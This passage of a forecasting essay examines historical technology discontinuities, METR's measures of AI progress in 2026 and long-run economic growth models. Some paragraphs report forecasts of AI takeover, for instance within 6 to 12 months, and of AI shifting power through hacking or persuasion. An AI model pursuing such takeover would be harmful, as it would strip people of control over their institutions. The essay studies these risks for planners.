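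| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) describes several technologies that made sudden jumps but were poor products. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could fire a small shell 25 miles into the air, but was only accurate enough to hit a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The cable stopped working after about a month.

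The full set of 88 shows the same pattern. Sixteen of the 38 trends measured what the team calls product features, which are desirable qualities other than the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Those sixteen trends had 32 of the 39 large discontinuities. A jump in one AI test score is therefore weak evidence of a jump in what AI can do for a hospital or an army.

### Why nuclear explosives and missiles jumped

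Inventors took about a thousand years to improve explosives from roughly half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. An early nuclear bomb was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. At the earlier rate of two doublings per thousand years, this further 2,250-fold gain (about eleven doublings) would have taken some 5,600 years. AI Impacts, using more detailed records, estimates about 7,000. If the same rough figures are instead taken to show linear growth, with explosives gaining 1.5 times the strength of TNT every thousand years, the gain would have taken three million years.

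Grace lists four features that might explain the jump. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, and atomic nuclei store far more energy than the chemicals in earlier explosives. A bomb also needs a critical mass of material to sustain a chain reaction, so its builders could not reach it through a series of slightly stronger explosives. By the time scientists understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. The American government spent about $23 billion in 2018 money, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Even so, AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons could produce a given explosion more cheaply.

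Intercontinental missiles jumped for a different reason. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is v/√2, which equals √(gR/2). For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 1,600 miles (2,575 kilometres), this is roughly 3,550 metres per second, or 6,900 knots.

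In AI Impacts' data, the previous speed record for crossing the Atlantic was 288 knots, set by a Lockheed Constellation aircraft in 1945. Any missile much slower than 6,900 knots would have fallen into the sea, so the first one to cross had to travel at more than twenty times the record speed. The Soviet R-7 did so at about 10,000 knots. Engineers had been improving rockets step by step, but their progress could not affect the Atlantic record until a rocket could fly that far. Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

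The same thing happened with aircraft. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of ocean liners. But no plane could cross the ocean nonstop until 1919, and by then planes were about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

A scenario in which AI suddenly takes over a job could rest on a similar threshold, which the writer should then name. Suppose a firm must keep a human reviewer until its system makes fewer than one serious error in ten thousand cases. Years of gradual improvement could then change the firm's staffing in a month, but a planner who had tracked the error rate would not be surprised.

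### Famous inventions with no robust jump

Penicillin cures syphilis, but the team found no discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from the disease. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. Doctors already had a drug nicknamed the "magic bullet", which seems to have worked about as well in patients who took it. Penicillin's main advantage was being much less unpleasant to take.

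Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in the amount one worker could clean in a day, but the data are too poor to make this estimate robust. Two obscure earlier gins appear to have made far bigger leaps, unless the records leave out intermediate steps. American cotton production was growing about as fast before Whitney's gin as after it.

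For the printing press, the team looked at how many books Western Europe produced. The figures are available only every fifty or hundred years and vary a good deal, and the jump after the press was not much larger than others in nearby centuries. The growth rate changed more clearly, with the number of books doubling every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it.

Sharp changes in the rate of progress were common. Grace counted 15 trends with at least one, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a scenario writer who includes a jump should usually make progress faster afterwards. But progress sometimes stalled after a jump. Nobody built a larger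 ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years, and nobody built higher than the tallest Egyptian pyramid for nearly four thousand.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a discontinuity of even ten years. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current boom in AI, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly that one result four years ahead of trend, in 2008, stands out on the graph.

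These figures don't measure how sudden a technology is for the people it affects. European ships improved over centuries, but the Aztecs encountered them all at once. A government that does not follow AI research could be similarly surprised, even if AI improved steadily in the laboratory.

### How the choice of curve changes a jump

If ships had been growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend, because a fivefold increase takes about 400 years at a growth rate of 0.4 per cent a year. But the Royal Navy's largest warships, which the team used as a substitute for a full record of large ships, had been growing faster and faster. Their sizes fit a hyperbolic curve, whose percentage growth rate rises with size until the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, here the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

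The difference arises because a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date. If size at date t is C / (T − t), where C is a constant and T is that finite date, the curve reaches five times the present size when a fifth of the remaining time is left. With 14 years left, a ship of that size built now would be about 11 years early. Even a ship a thousand times the present size would be less than 14 years early, because the curve passes every finite size before T.

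The choice of curve also changes the count for warships. Their tonnage record has eleven discontinuities of more than ten years if the past trend is treated as linear or exponential, as is usual, and none if it is treated as hyperbolic. The hyperbola fits the past data better, but it also predicted infinitely large ships. A writer who claims that an AI system was or will be far ahead of trend should say which curve the claim assumes and test it against at least one other.

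### From rates to chances

AI Impacts found at least one large robust discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent. The average trend had 0.001 of them a year. They made up 1.4 per cent of new data points and contributed 14 per cent of total progress.

These figures can give a planner very different answers. If every year carries the same independent chance, the probability of at least one large jump in ten years is

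1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent. If every new data point carries the same chance, the probability over fifty new points is

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51,

or about 51 per cent. The two rates are consistent for the historical trends, where a new data point came roughly every fourteen years and fifty points would have taken about 700 years. AI developers can publish fifty results on a popular test within a year or two. The planner therefore has to decide whether jumps come with the passing of time or with each new advance. Even on the second view, 51 per cent is probably too high for fifty test results, since many of them will be minor variations on the same system.

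The yearly rate is uncertain. AI Impacts got 0.001 by calculating a rate for each trend and averaging the results. When the team instead pooled the years from all the trends, the rate fell to about 0.0002, because a few trends include thousands of early years with poor data.

The 14 per cent figure is more useful to a planner worried about one particular level of ability, such as the point at which AI can do all the work of an AI researcher. If that level is equally likely to lie anywhere along the trend, there is roughly a 14 per cent chance that a large jump will carry AI past it. Otherwise AI will reach it by smaller steps, which could still follow one another quickly.

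### Sempere's count of 50 technologies

All these rates come from trends that somebody expected to contain a jump. The team searched for likely examples and offered a bounty for suggestions in 2015. It therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. However, the team examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period, which would bias the rates downward.

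Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also contributed to the AI Impacts research, tried to avoid the problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, a list not compiled with jumps in mind. He read briefly about each and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, a rate of 24 per cent of the 50 technologies.

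Sempere's "big" was a looser standard than AI Impacts' "large and robust", so he guessed that a closer study would confirm only about a third of the 12. That left 4 out of 50, or 8 per cent, which he rounded to 10. AI Impacts' earlier findings give the guess some support. It had already investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere considered plausible cases of a big jump, and had found large robust discontinuities in three. That proportion would leave about 5 of his 12, or 10 per cent of the list.

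Sempere worried that the stricter standard removes real jumps that lack good data, such as printing, which he counted as a big discontinuity. His method depends on one person's quick judgements, and he suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps. But his sample fits the question a planner would ask, and his 10 per cent is a better starting point than 32 per cent when the planner knows nothing else about a technology.

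Sempere also estimated that the jumps took an average of 88 years to arrive, leaving out printing and counting from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. This is roughly a 1 per cent chance a year for a technology that has a big jump at some point. For AI he raised the figures to a 30 per cent chance of ever having a large robust jump and 2 per cent a year if it does, but admitted he had no principled way of choosing them. Over ten years they imply a probability of 0.3 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 5 per cent. That is five times the figure from AI Impacts' yearly rate, and most of the difference comes from his opinion about AI.

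### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual progress

In 2021 Paul Christiano debated these cases with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano expected AI to improve gradually. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make, so if many people are trying, someone will make the worse version first. AI slightly below human level should therefore arrive and change the economy before AI above human level arrives.

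Yudkowsky expected a sudden transition. Human and chimpanzee brains are biologically similar, yet only humans took over the planet, which suggested to him that a small change in design can have enormous effects. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for the abilities that made humans powerful, whereas AI companies spend heavily to get the abilities they want. Yudkowsky thought this overestimated the companies, because people often overlook valuable ideas, so a single project might find a decisive one before its competitors.

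Christiano took the rarity of past jumps as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky, replied that physics determined the power of the first nuclear bomb, and that nobody could have estimated it by studying the first steam engines or telescopes. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, accepted that the bomb was a special case but said that it relied on entirely new physics, which gave people a reason to expect a jump beforehand. He saw nothing comparable in AI and thought the starting probability of a jump might be as low as 5 per cent.

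The nuclear case supports part of each argument. A forecaster who extended the trend in chemical explosives would have been badly wrong, as Bensinger says. But physicists could calculate the energy in a nucleus before anyone built a bomb, and that calculation was a better guide than the trend. Someone who expects a jump in AI should likewise be able to name the mechanism that would cause it, as fission caused the jump in explosive power.

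AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* goes through the main reasons to expect a sudden jump in progress around artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for human-level AI. One is that a company with a single human-level system could quickly run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts answers that this is true of all software. A new audio player spreads to millions of machines, but on each it replaces a slightly worse player, so progress jumps only if the new program is already far better than the old one.

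Another argument for a sudden jump is that AI could speed up its own development. The group replied that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast enough to dominate events. It said the argument would be strong if there were a good reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop. It added that even such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. At the time, the group had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years' progress, and it called the base rate extremely low. In 2020 Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

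### AI progress in 2026 on the same measure

There is now some evidence of a feedback loop. Four researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that the company's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judged by scores on well-specified tests, and that help from AI models was the main reason. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

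METR's figures for public models also point to a faster pace. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the length of task leading models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. In January 2026, METR had reported a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. The best public models had reached tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

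On AI Impacts' measure, this would hardly count as a jump. A year at the new pace brings 3.3 doublings, which would have taken 23 months at the old one, so AI gains about 11 months on its earlier trend each year. It would take more than ten years to get ten years ahead, and it would get there gradually, without a single large advance. But the practical difference after one year is large. Starting from 27-hour tasks, AI would reach tasks of about 89 hours (just over two working weeks) at the old pace and about 270 hours (nearly seven weeks) at the new one. By then planners would have passed one of the points at which Sarma and colleagues advised them to revisit their longer timelines.

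A threshold of ten years ahead of trend suits ships and bridges, which improved slowly. A model ten years ahead of METR's current trend would be 33 doublings ahead and could complete tasks about ten billion times as long as today's models can. A smaller jump would be enough to make a scenario alarming.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The task lengths were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current pace. That would matter for predicting when AI will handle month-long projects, but it would shift all models together and so would not create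 a false jump.

However, METR's scale can create an apparent jump. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's scale shows both as tenfold gains, so a model that made either would look equally far ahead of trend.

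A bigger doubt is whether the tests reflect real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they favour tidy tasks with clear answers. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handled much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend would suggest. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly than the trend predicted. AI Impacts found the same gap between a product's features and its purpose. The gap is a good reason not to treat seven-week test tasks as seven weeks of ordinary work.

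Christiano has nevertheless become much more worried. In November 2026 he saw a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this forecast an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover. The blogger thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. This view is consistent with his claim that AI improves without jumps, because a smooth curve can be very steep. But the world economy would not have time to double over four years first, so the takeoff would not be slow by his own definition.

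The nearest thing to a jump in 2026 was in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The trend was little more than a year old, so AI Impacts might well not have called even a far larger jump robust.

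It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so more spending may explain much of the rise. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

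Seven months is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for counting a jump, but Anthropic still considered the model dangerous enough to give it first to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Planners can more usefully compare the size of a lead with the time an institution needs to respond. A hospital network that takes a year to replace vulnerable software can't adjust in time to a capability that arrives seven months early, even if that jump is small compared with the telegraph's.

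## Long-run growth figures and the forecasts drawn from them

AI Impacts counted jumps in particular technologies, while other forecasters study the whole world economy, using estimates of output (the value of everything people produce in a year) that go back 10,000 years or more. In the series Roodman (2020) compiled for *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, world output took about 6,000 years to double after 10,000 BC and 19 years after 2000. If growth has sped up that much before, it could do so again, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause.

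People read such figures in two main ways. Some see a single curve, in which the growth rate has risen with the size of the economy throughout history. Others see a few long eras, each with its own steady growth rate, separated by revolutions. Scenario writers who extend the curve get a date by which growth becomes enormous, while those who expect another revolution predict a much faster economy but have only a rough idea of when it will arrive.

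### Growth that rises with size

The economist Michael Kremer explained in 1993 why growth might be faster in a larger population. A larger population has more people who might think of something useful, and everyone can use an idea once one person has had it. For most of history, better ways of producing food led to more people, while the average person stayed close to subsistence. The additional people then produced more ideas, which allowed the population to grow further.

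Leaving aside wear and chance, Roodman's version of this relationship is

g = s·y^B,

where g is the growth rate, y the size of the economy or population, and s a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Kremer's estimates of B for world population were slightly above 1. Roodman's preferred estimate for world output is about 0.55, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half.

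Any B above zero makes growth hyperbolic, and the equation gives the date at which output becomes infinite. Since g is the yearly change in y divided by y, the equation is the same as dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). It follows that y^(−B) falls by the same amount, sB, every year. When it reaches zero, y is infinite. From a point where growth is g, this takes

y^(−B) / (sB) = 1 / (B·g) years.

With B at 0.55 and growth starting at 3 per cent a year, output would become infinite in about 61 years. The first doubling would take 19 years, the next 13, then 9, then 6, each about two-thirds as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 61 years, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. Growth would pass 30 per cent a year about six years before the end. Ten years at that rate would multiply output as much as 89 years at 3 per cent.

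One such forecast has already reached its date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two of his students fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), it was closer to the truth in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, but population began to fall behind it around 1993. The curve implied more than 25 billion people by 2020, whereas the United Nations put the population in 2024 at about 8.2 billion, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reports. It failed because prosperity had stopped leading to larger families, a change nobody could have predicted from the earlier population figures.

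### Roodman's model and its moving date

Plagues and lucky inventions push real economies off any smooth curve. Roodman therefore borrowed mathematics from finance to build a model with random shocks:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW.

The part in brackets combines growth from reinvested output with a slow loss, δ, as things wear out and knowledge disappears. The last part adds random shocks at every instant, and σ sets their size. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), an account for general readers, shows twenty simulated histories that all start from the actual output of 10,000 BC. Growth explodes by 3000 BC in one of them and still has not exploded by AD 5000 in others.

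Infinite output is almost certain in Roodman's fitted model, although he had hoped that randomness would make it possible but not inevitable. The probability that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Starting from the output of 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

The median forecast of 2047 is much earlier than 2080, the approximate date reached by adding the 61 years calculated above to 2019. Most of the difference comes from the growth rate. With Roodman's values for s and B, the curve implies growth of about 7 per cent in 2019, but in his data the world economy grew by 2.9 per cent that year. The 2047 forecast therefore assumes that growth will quickly return to the curve.

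The median date also changes with the data used, so planners should not treat 2047 as a deadline. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median was 2031, and adding 19 more years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047. An alternative series by the economic historian Brad De Long, also stopped in 2000, gave a median of 2022. Varying the start date and the number of recent years included gave dates from 2041 to 2073.

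The model also fits the Industrial Revolution poorly. Roodman fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated many paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those paths, and a result that far from the middle in either direction has a probability of about 0.1. That alone would be unremarkable, but the next two points, 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier surges. If the model were right, three particular points would all be that high about once in a thousand cases. The four points since 1990 were all at low percentiles. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, as people who believe in separate eras would expect.

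### Why nobody expects infinite output

Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, and gives several reasons why the equation must fail first. The equation treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. It leaves out the limited flow of energy from the sun and the Earth's interior. It also assumes that people keep investing the same share of output in the same things, however much the world changes.

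A model without the infinity can still produce a huge increase or a collapse. In one simulation, Roodman let economic activity use up natural resources. Output took off as before, then fell to almost nothing as resources ran down. He takes the infinity as a sign that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable and could go sharply up or down. This is a reason for scenario writers to include more extreme cases in both directions, though it gives little indication of how likely each one is.

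### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of world output as a combination of exponential curves. Each curve represents an era, or mode, of growth at a constant rate. A new mode starts too small to notice, but it grows much faster than the old one and eventually makes up most of the economy.

In the simplest version, total output is the sum of the modes. Hanson preferred a version that lets old and new modes help or replace each other, combining two modes x and z as

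(x^a + z^a)^(1/a).

If a is 1, this is the simple sum. The higher a is, the sharper the change from one mode to the next. In the best fit, the change to farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, was sharp (a = 2.4), and the change to industry was very gradual (a = 0.094).

| Mode | Doubling time | How many times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
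| Foraging | 224,000 years | 152 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 |

Hanson then asked how fast the next growth mode would be if it were faster than industry by one of these ratios. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by 144, 152 and 246 gives doubling times of about 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. A revised version from December 2000 gives a doubling time in days, though Hanson writes there that the evidence only "weakly suggests" such a mode might appear within a century.

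The three ratios agree closely, but there are only three, and one compares human economies with the evolution of animal brains. The result also depends on industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, and the world economy has never doubled that fast. Hanson gets this figure by treating the present as the middle of a long transition to industry, centred on 2020. In a simple sum of four growth modes, which fits the data almost as well, industry's doubling time is 15 years and the next mode's could be anywhere from about 18 days to four years.

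Hanson tested both versions by refitting them to data that ended in 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in his data. The version he preferred predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry forty years too late. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, so he trusted the model more for growth rates than for the timing of transitions. His methods gave dates from 1963 to 2162 for the next mode. Two of the dates from his preferred version, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he wrote.

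The preferred version has probably overestimated growth since then as well. In this model, growth at the midpoint of a transition is the average of the old and new rates, or about 5.5 per cent a year around 2020. Roodman's series shows 2.9 per cent for 2019. The two series are not quite comparable, because Hanson used De Long's figures, which include an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for new and better goods. Spread evenly, that adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, which would explain only part of the difference.

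Hanson's model, like the single curve, can end in a singularity. Roodman points out that this would happen if each growth mode kept arriving sooner and growing faster than the last. The forecasts differ more if the Industrial Revolution was a one-time event.

### How much anyone knows about ancient output

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined several data sets, including recent archaeological ones, to see whether the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for this. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off transition explains the data at least as well as a long-standing trend.

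Garfinkel mainly objects that most of the ancient figures are guesses. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer and Roodman both relied for this period on the population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

Output figures need a further assumption about how much each person produced. Roodman uses 400 dollars a year (in 1990 prices) for everyone living in or before 10,000 BC. He assumes income per person rose and fell with population between the few later dates that have independent estimates. His series therefore shows income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death left the surviving Europeans better off.

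The populations of foraging societies are even harder to estimate. Hanson used an estimate of half a million people for the period between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Roodman checked the original calculation and found that its own numbers gave 9.65 million. If the larger number were right, population would have fallen by more than half before 10,000 BC, which is inconsistent with steady exponential growth. Roodman used an older set of guesses rather than the larger number.

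A single uncertain estimate can determine whether growth appears to accelerate. In Roodman's table, world population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 168 million in AD 1 and 438 million in 1500. On average it doubled every 1,860 years in the first period and every 1,090 years in the second, so growth seems to have sped up considerably. If the population in AD 1 was really 252 million, one and a half times the estimate, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 1,880 years, and the acceleration disappears. An error of this size is possible, since one widely used database puts the uncertainty for that date at 75 per cent either way.

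Roodman tested how errors in the ancient figures would affect his forecast. He multiplied or divided every figure by a factor that reflected its uncertainty, up to 2.7 for the earliest, and the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But each test moved all the ancient figures in the same direction. An error at a single date, as in the example of AD 1, could change the shape of the curve much more.

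### Replies from Christiano and Roodman

Paul Christiano, who also argued for gradual progress in the debate over sudden jumps, accepted much of this. In a reply to Garfinkel, he agreed that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too poor to show an acceleration. But he thought this should only make people less certain and return them to whichever view they had found more plausible before seeing the data.

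He found continuous acceleration more plausible than two sudden changes in the growth rate. It seemed at least as natural, once one allows for a lot of random variation, and it needs fewer parameters. Roodman's model has four, while Hanson's has eight. A model with more parameters can fit a wider range of histories, so a good fit is less impressive, and each particular version of the model was less likely to begin with.

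Christiano also argued that the better data after 1500 show growth rising over several centuries, which a few fixed growth rates don't fit well. Garfinkel replied that a transition from farming to industry could itself have taken centuries, and that nobody should expect it to follow a neat curve. For example, potatoes and maize from the Americas may have caused much of the early rise in population elsewhere. He also thought growth had different causes in different eras. Before industry, farmers cleared land and bred better crops, but organised research hardly existed.

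Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested a narrow definition, in which the growth rate rises in direct proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1). Growth accelerates towards infinity for any B above zero, so disproving Kremer's value of 1 would not rule out Roodman's estimate of 0.55.

This is a fair correction, but the evidence from before industry is still weak. When Garfinkel estimated B from population figures up to 1700, he got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both steady growth and acceleration almost as strong as Roodman's. The two can't be told apart using the older figures, so the case for a curve that began with farming depends heavily on data from the last five centuries and on how plausible one finds Kremer's explanation.

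The historical record gives only a weak base rate for another revolution. If farming and industry count as two accelerations in 12,000 years, the chance of another in the next century is about 2 per cent. But Roodman's series contains only about 15.5 doublings of output since 10,000 BC, so the rate per doubling is about 13 per cent. A century of growth at 3 per cent contains 4.3 doublings, which makes the chance about 45 per cent. As with jumps in technology, the estimate depends on whether opportunities for change come with time or with growth, and two cases are too few to show which.

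### The slowdown since the 1960s

The best data are also the hardest to reconcile with the view that growth will keep accelerating. In Roodman's series, world output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and by between 3 and 4 per cent a year in every decade since, whereas his fitted curve implies that growth rose from about 2.5 per cent in 1965 to 7 per cent in 2019.

In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since AD 1. The first took about 1,000 years, and the next nine took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15, 20 and more than 20. Each doubling was at least as fast as the one before until the last two, which were slower. Christiano still bet that acceleration would resume, and expected the economy to be doubling every few years at some point in the next 20 to 80 years.

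He prefers to measure history in doublings because this makes rapid acceleration look common, but it also makes the slowdown look more serious. The years since 1960 are only 3 per cent of the time since AD 1, but they contain almost a third of the doublings. A reader commenting on Christiano's post similarly observed that output had doubled three times since 1965 while growth fell from about 6 per cent to 3.5 per cent, and knew of no earlier case in which three doublings had left growth lower. The highest growth rates might therefore already be in the past.

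Population explains much of the slowdown. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that population growth reliably falls at high levels of development, and that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility. It adds that this limit might not hold if machines could replace human labour. Most serious arguments that AI could cause explosive economic growth rest on this exception.

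### From curves to causes

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) develops the argument. He defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year and asks whether it could happen by 2100. He uses the long-run figures mainly to support an explanation of growth, which he then applies to AI.

In Kremer's loop, ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Income per person in those countries has since grown steadily at about 2 per cent a year. World output kept accelerating for longer because population was still growing quickly elsewhere and poorer countries were catching up. If AI systems could do people's work in both production and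 research, the loop could resume, because more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

Whether growth accelerates depends on what happens after output doubles. If the extra output pays for enough new inputs to more than double output again, each round is bigger than the last. Suppose that output is

Y = A·K^0.4·L^0.6,

where A is technology, K capital such as machines and buildings, and L labour. A doubling of output eventually doubles the stock of capital. Technology responds much less, because new ideas get harder to find. From American data for 1930 to 2015, Roodman derived a figure which implies that doubling output, and research spending with it, eventually improves technology by only about 19 per cent.

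If the workforce also doubles, as it tended to before 1880, the new inputs can produce 1.19 × 2^0.4 × 2^0.6, or about 2.4 times as much as before, and growth accelerates. If the workforce doesn't grow in response, they can produce only 1.19 × 2^0.4, or about 1.6 times as much. The loop then can't sustain growth without something outside it, such as a rising number of researchers. If AI takes the role of labour, the figure returns to about 2.4.

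Growth could accelerate without AI replacing every worker. In the example, acceleration begins once AI accounts for about 58 per cent of labour's contribution to output. At 50 per cent, each doubling allows only a 1.9-fold increase, which is slightly too little. The exact threshold isn't meaningful, because the exponents are only illustrative and the research figure is uncertain. But unlike a fitted curve, the example gives a scenario writer specific assumptions to defend about how much of the work AI can do and how hard new ideas are to find.

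The example also assumes that plentiful AI can make up for scarce human work. If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit total output, just as testing and approval limited software releases in the earlier calculation. Davidson considers this objection and several others: growth of 30 per cent is far outside anything on record, research has brought diminishing returns, and critics say no part of the economy shows signs of such an explosion. He finds some of these objections partly convincing and concludes that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain.

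Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible too. He puts about 75 per cent probability on a family of models in which income grew steadily over the past century because a growing number of researchers made up for ideas getting harder to find. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly, and so will income. In these models, the steady growth of the recent past was temporary and would end even without AI.

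Economists who forecast growth to 2100 mostly expect it to be moderate. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, the average forecast was that income per person would grow by 2.1 per cent a year, and every expert thought it at least 90 per cent likely that growth would average below 5 per cent. However, the participants saw only twentieth-century data, and the survey did not mention AI. They rated their own expertise on the question at 6 out of 10.

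Their forecast rests on a shorter but much better record, though the forecast's theoretical basis is weaker than it may seem. Many models produce constant growth only because the economist assumes that technology improves at a constant rate. When a model tries to explain technology as well, growth usually stays constant only if one number has exactly the right value, and a slight change in that number sends growth towards infinity or zero. A baseline of 2 or 3 per cent growth is reasonable for the next decade or so, but much less secure for the rest of the century.

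METR's assessment of Anthropic points to the proposed feedback in one kind of research. Davidson's argument requires it across most of the economy, including the parts that build power stations and chip factories. The small effects on wages and software releases found so far suggest that the feedback has not yet spread that widely.

### Output as a measure for planning

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that planners might not know when they need to act even if they had a correct forecast of world output, which is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). He thinks people trying to reduce the risks of AI should care most about the point of no return, after which they can do little to reduce them. That point could come before AI has any visible effect on growth.

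The Spanish conquests, which he had used as precedents for an AI takeover, show that power may shift with little visible effect on world output. In Roodman's series, output grew by about 0.24 per cent a year in the sixteenth century, slightly less than in the century before. The figures are rough, but no one could tell from them that two empires had fallen. An AI that was very good at hacking or persuasion could similarly shift power long before it contributed much to the economy.

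Faster growth can also be noticed late because the sector driving it starts small. In the exchange over Garfinkel's essay, Christiano describes how an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two could eventually dominate the whole. Suppose it doubles every two years while everything else grows at 3 per cent. When it makes up 1 per cent of the economy, it adds about 0.4 percentage points to growth, which is easy to mistake for a good year. About seven years later, it makes up 10 per cent and adds about 4 points. A planner who waited for a clear change in world output would let most of those seven years pass before acting.

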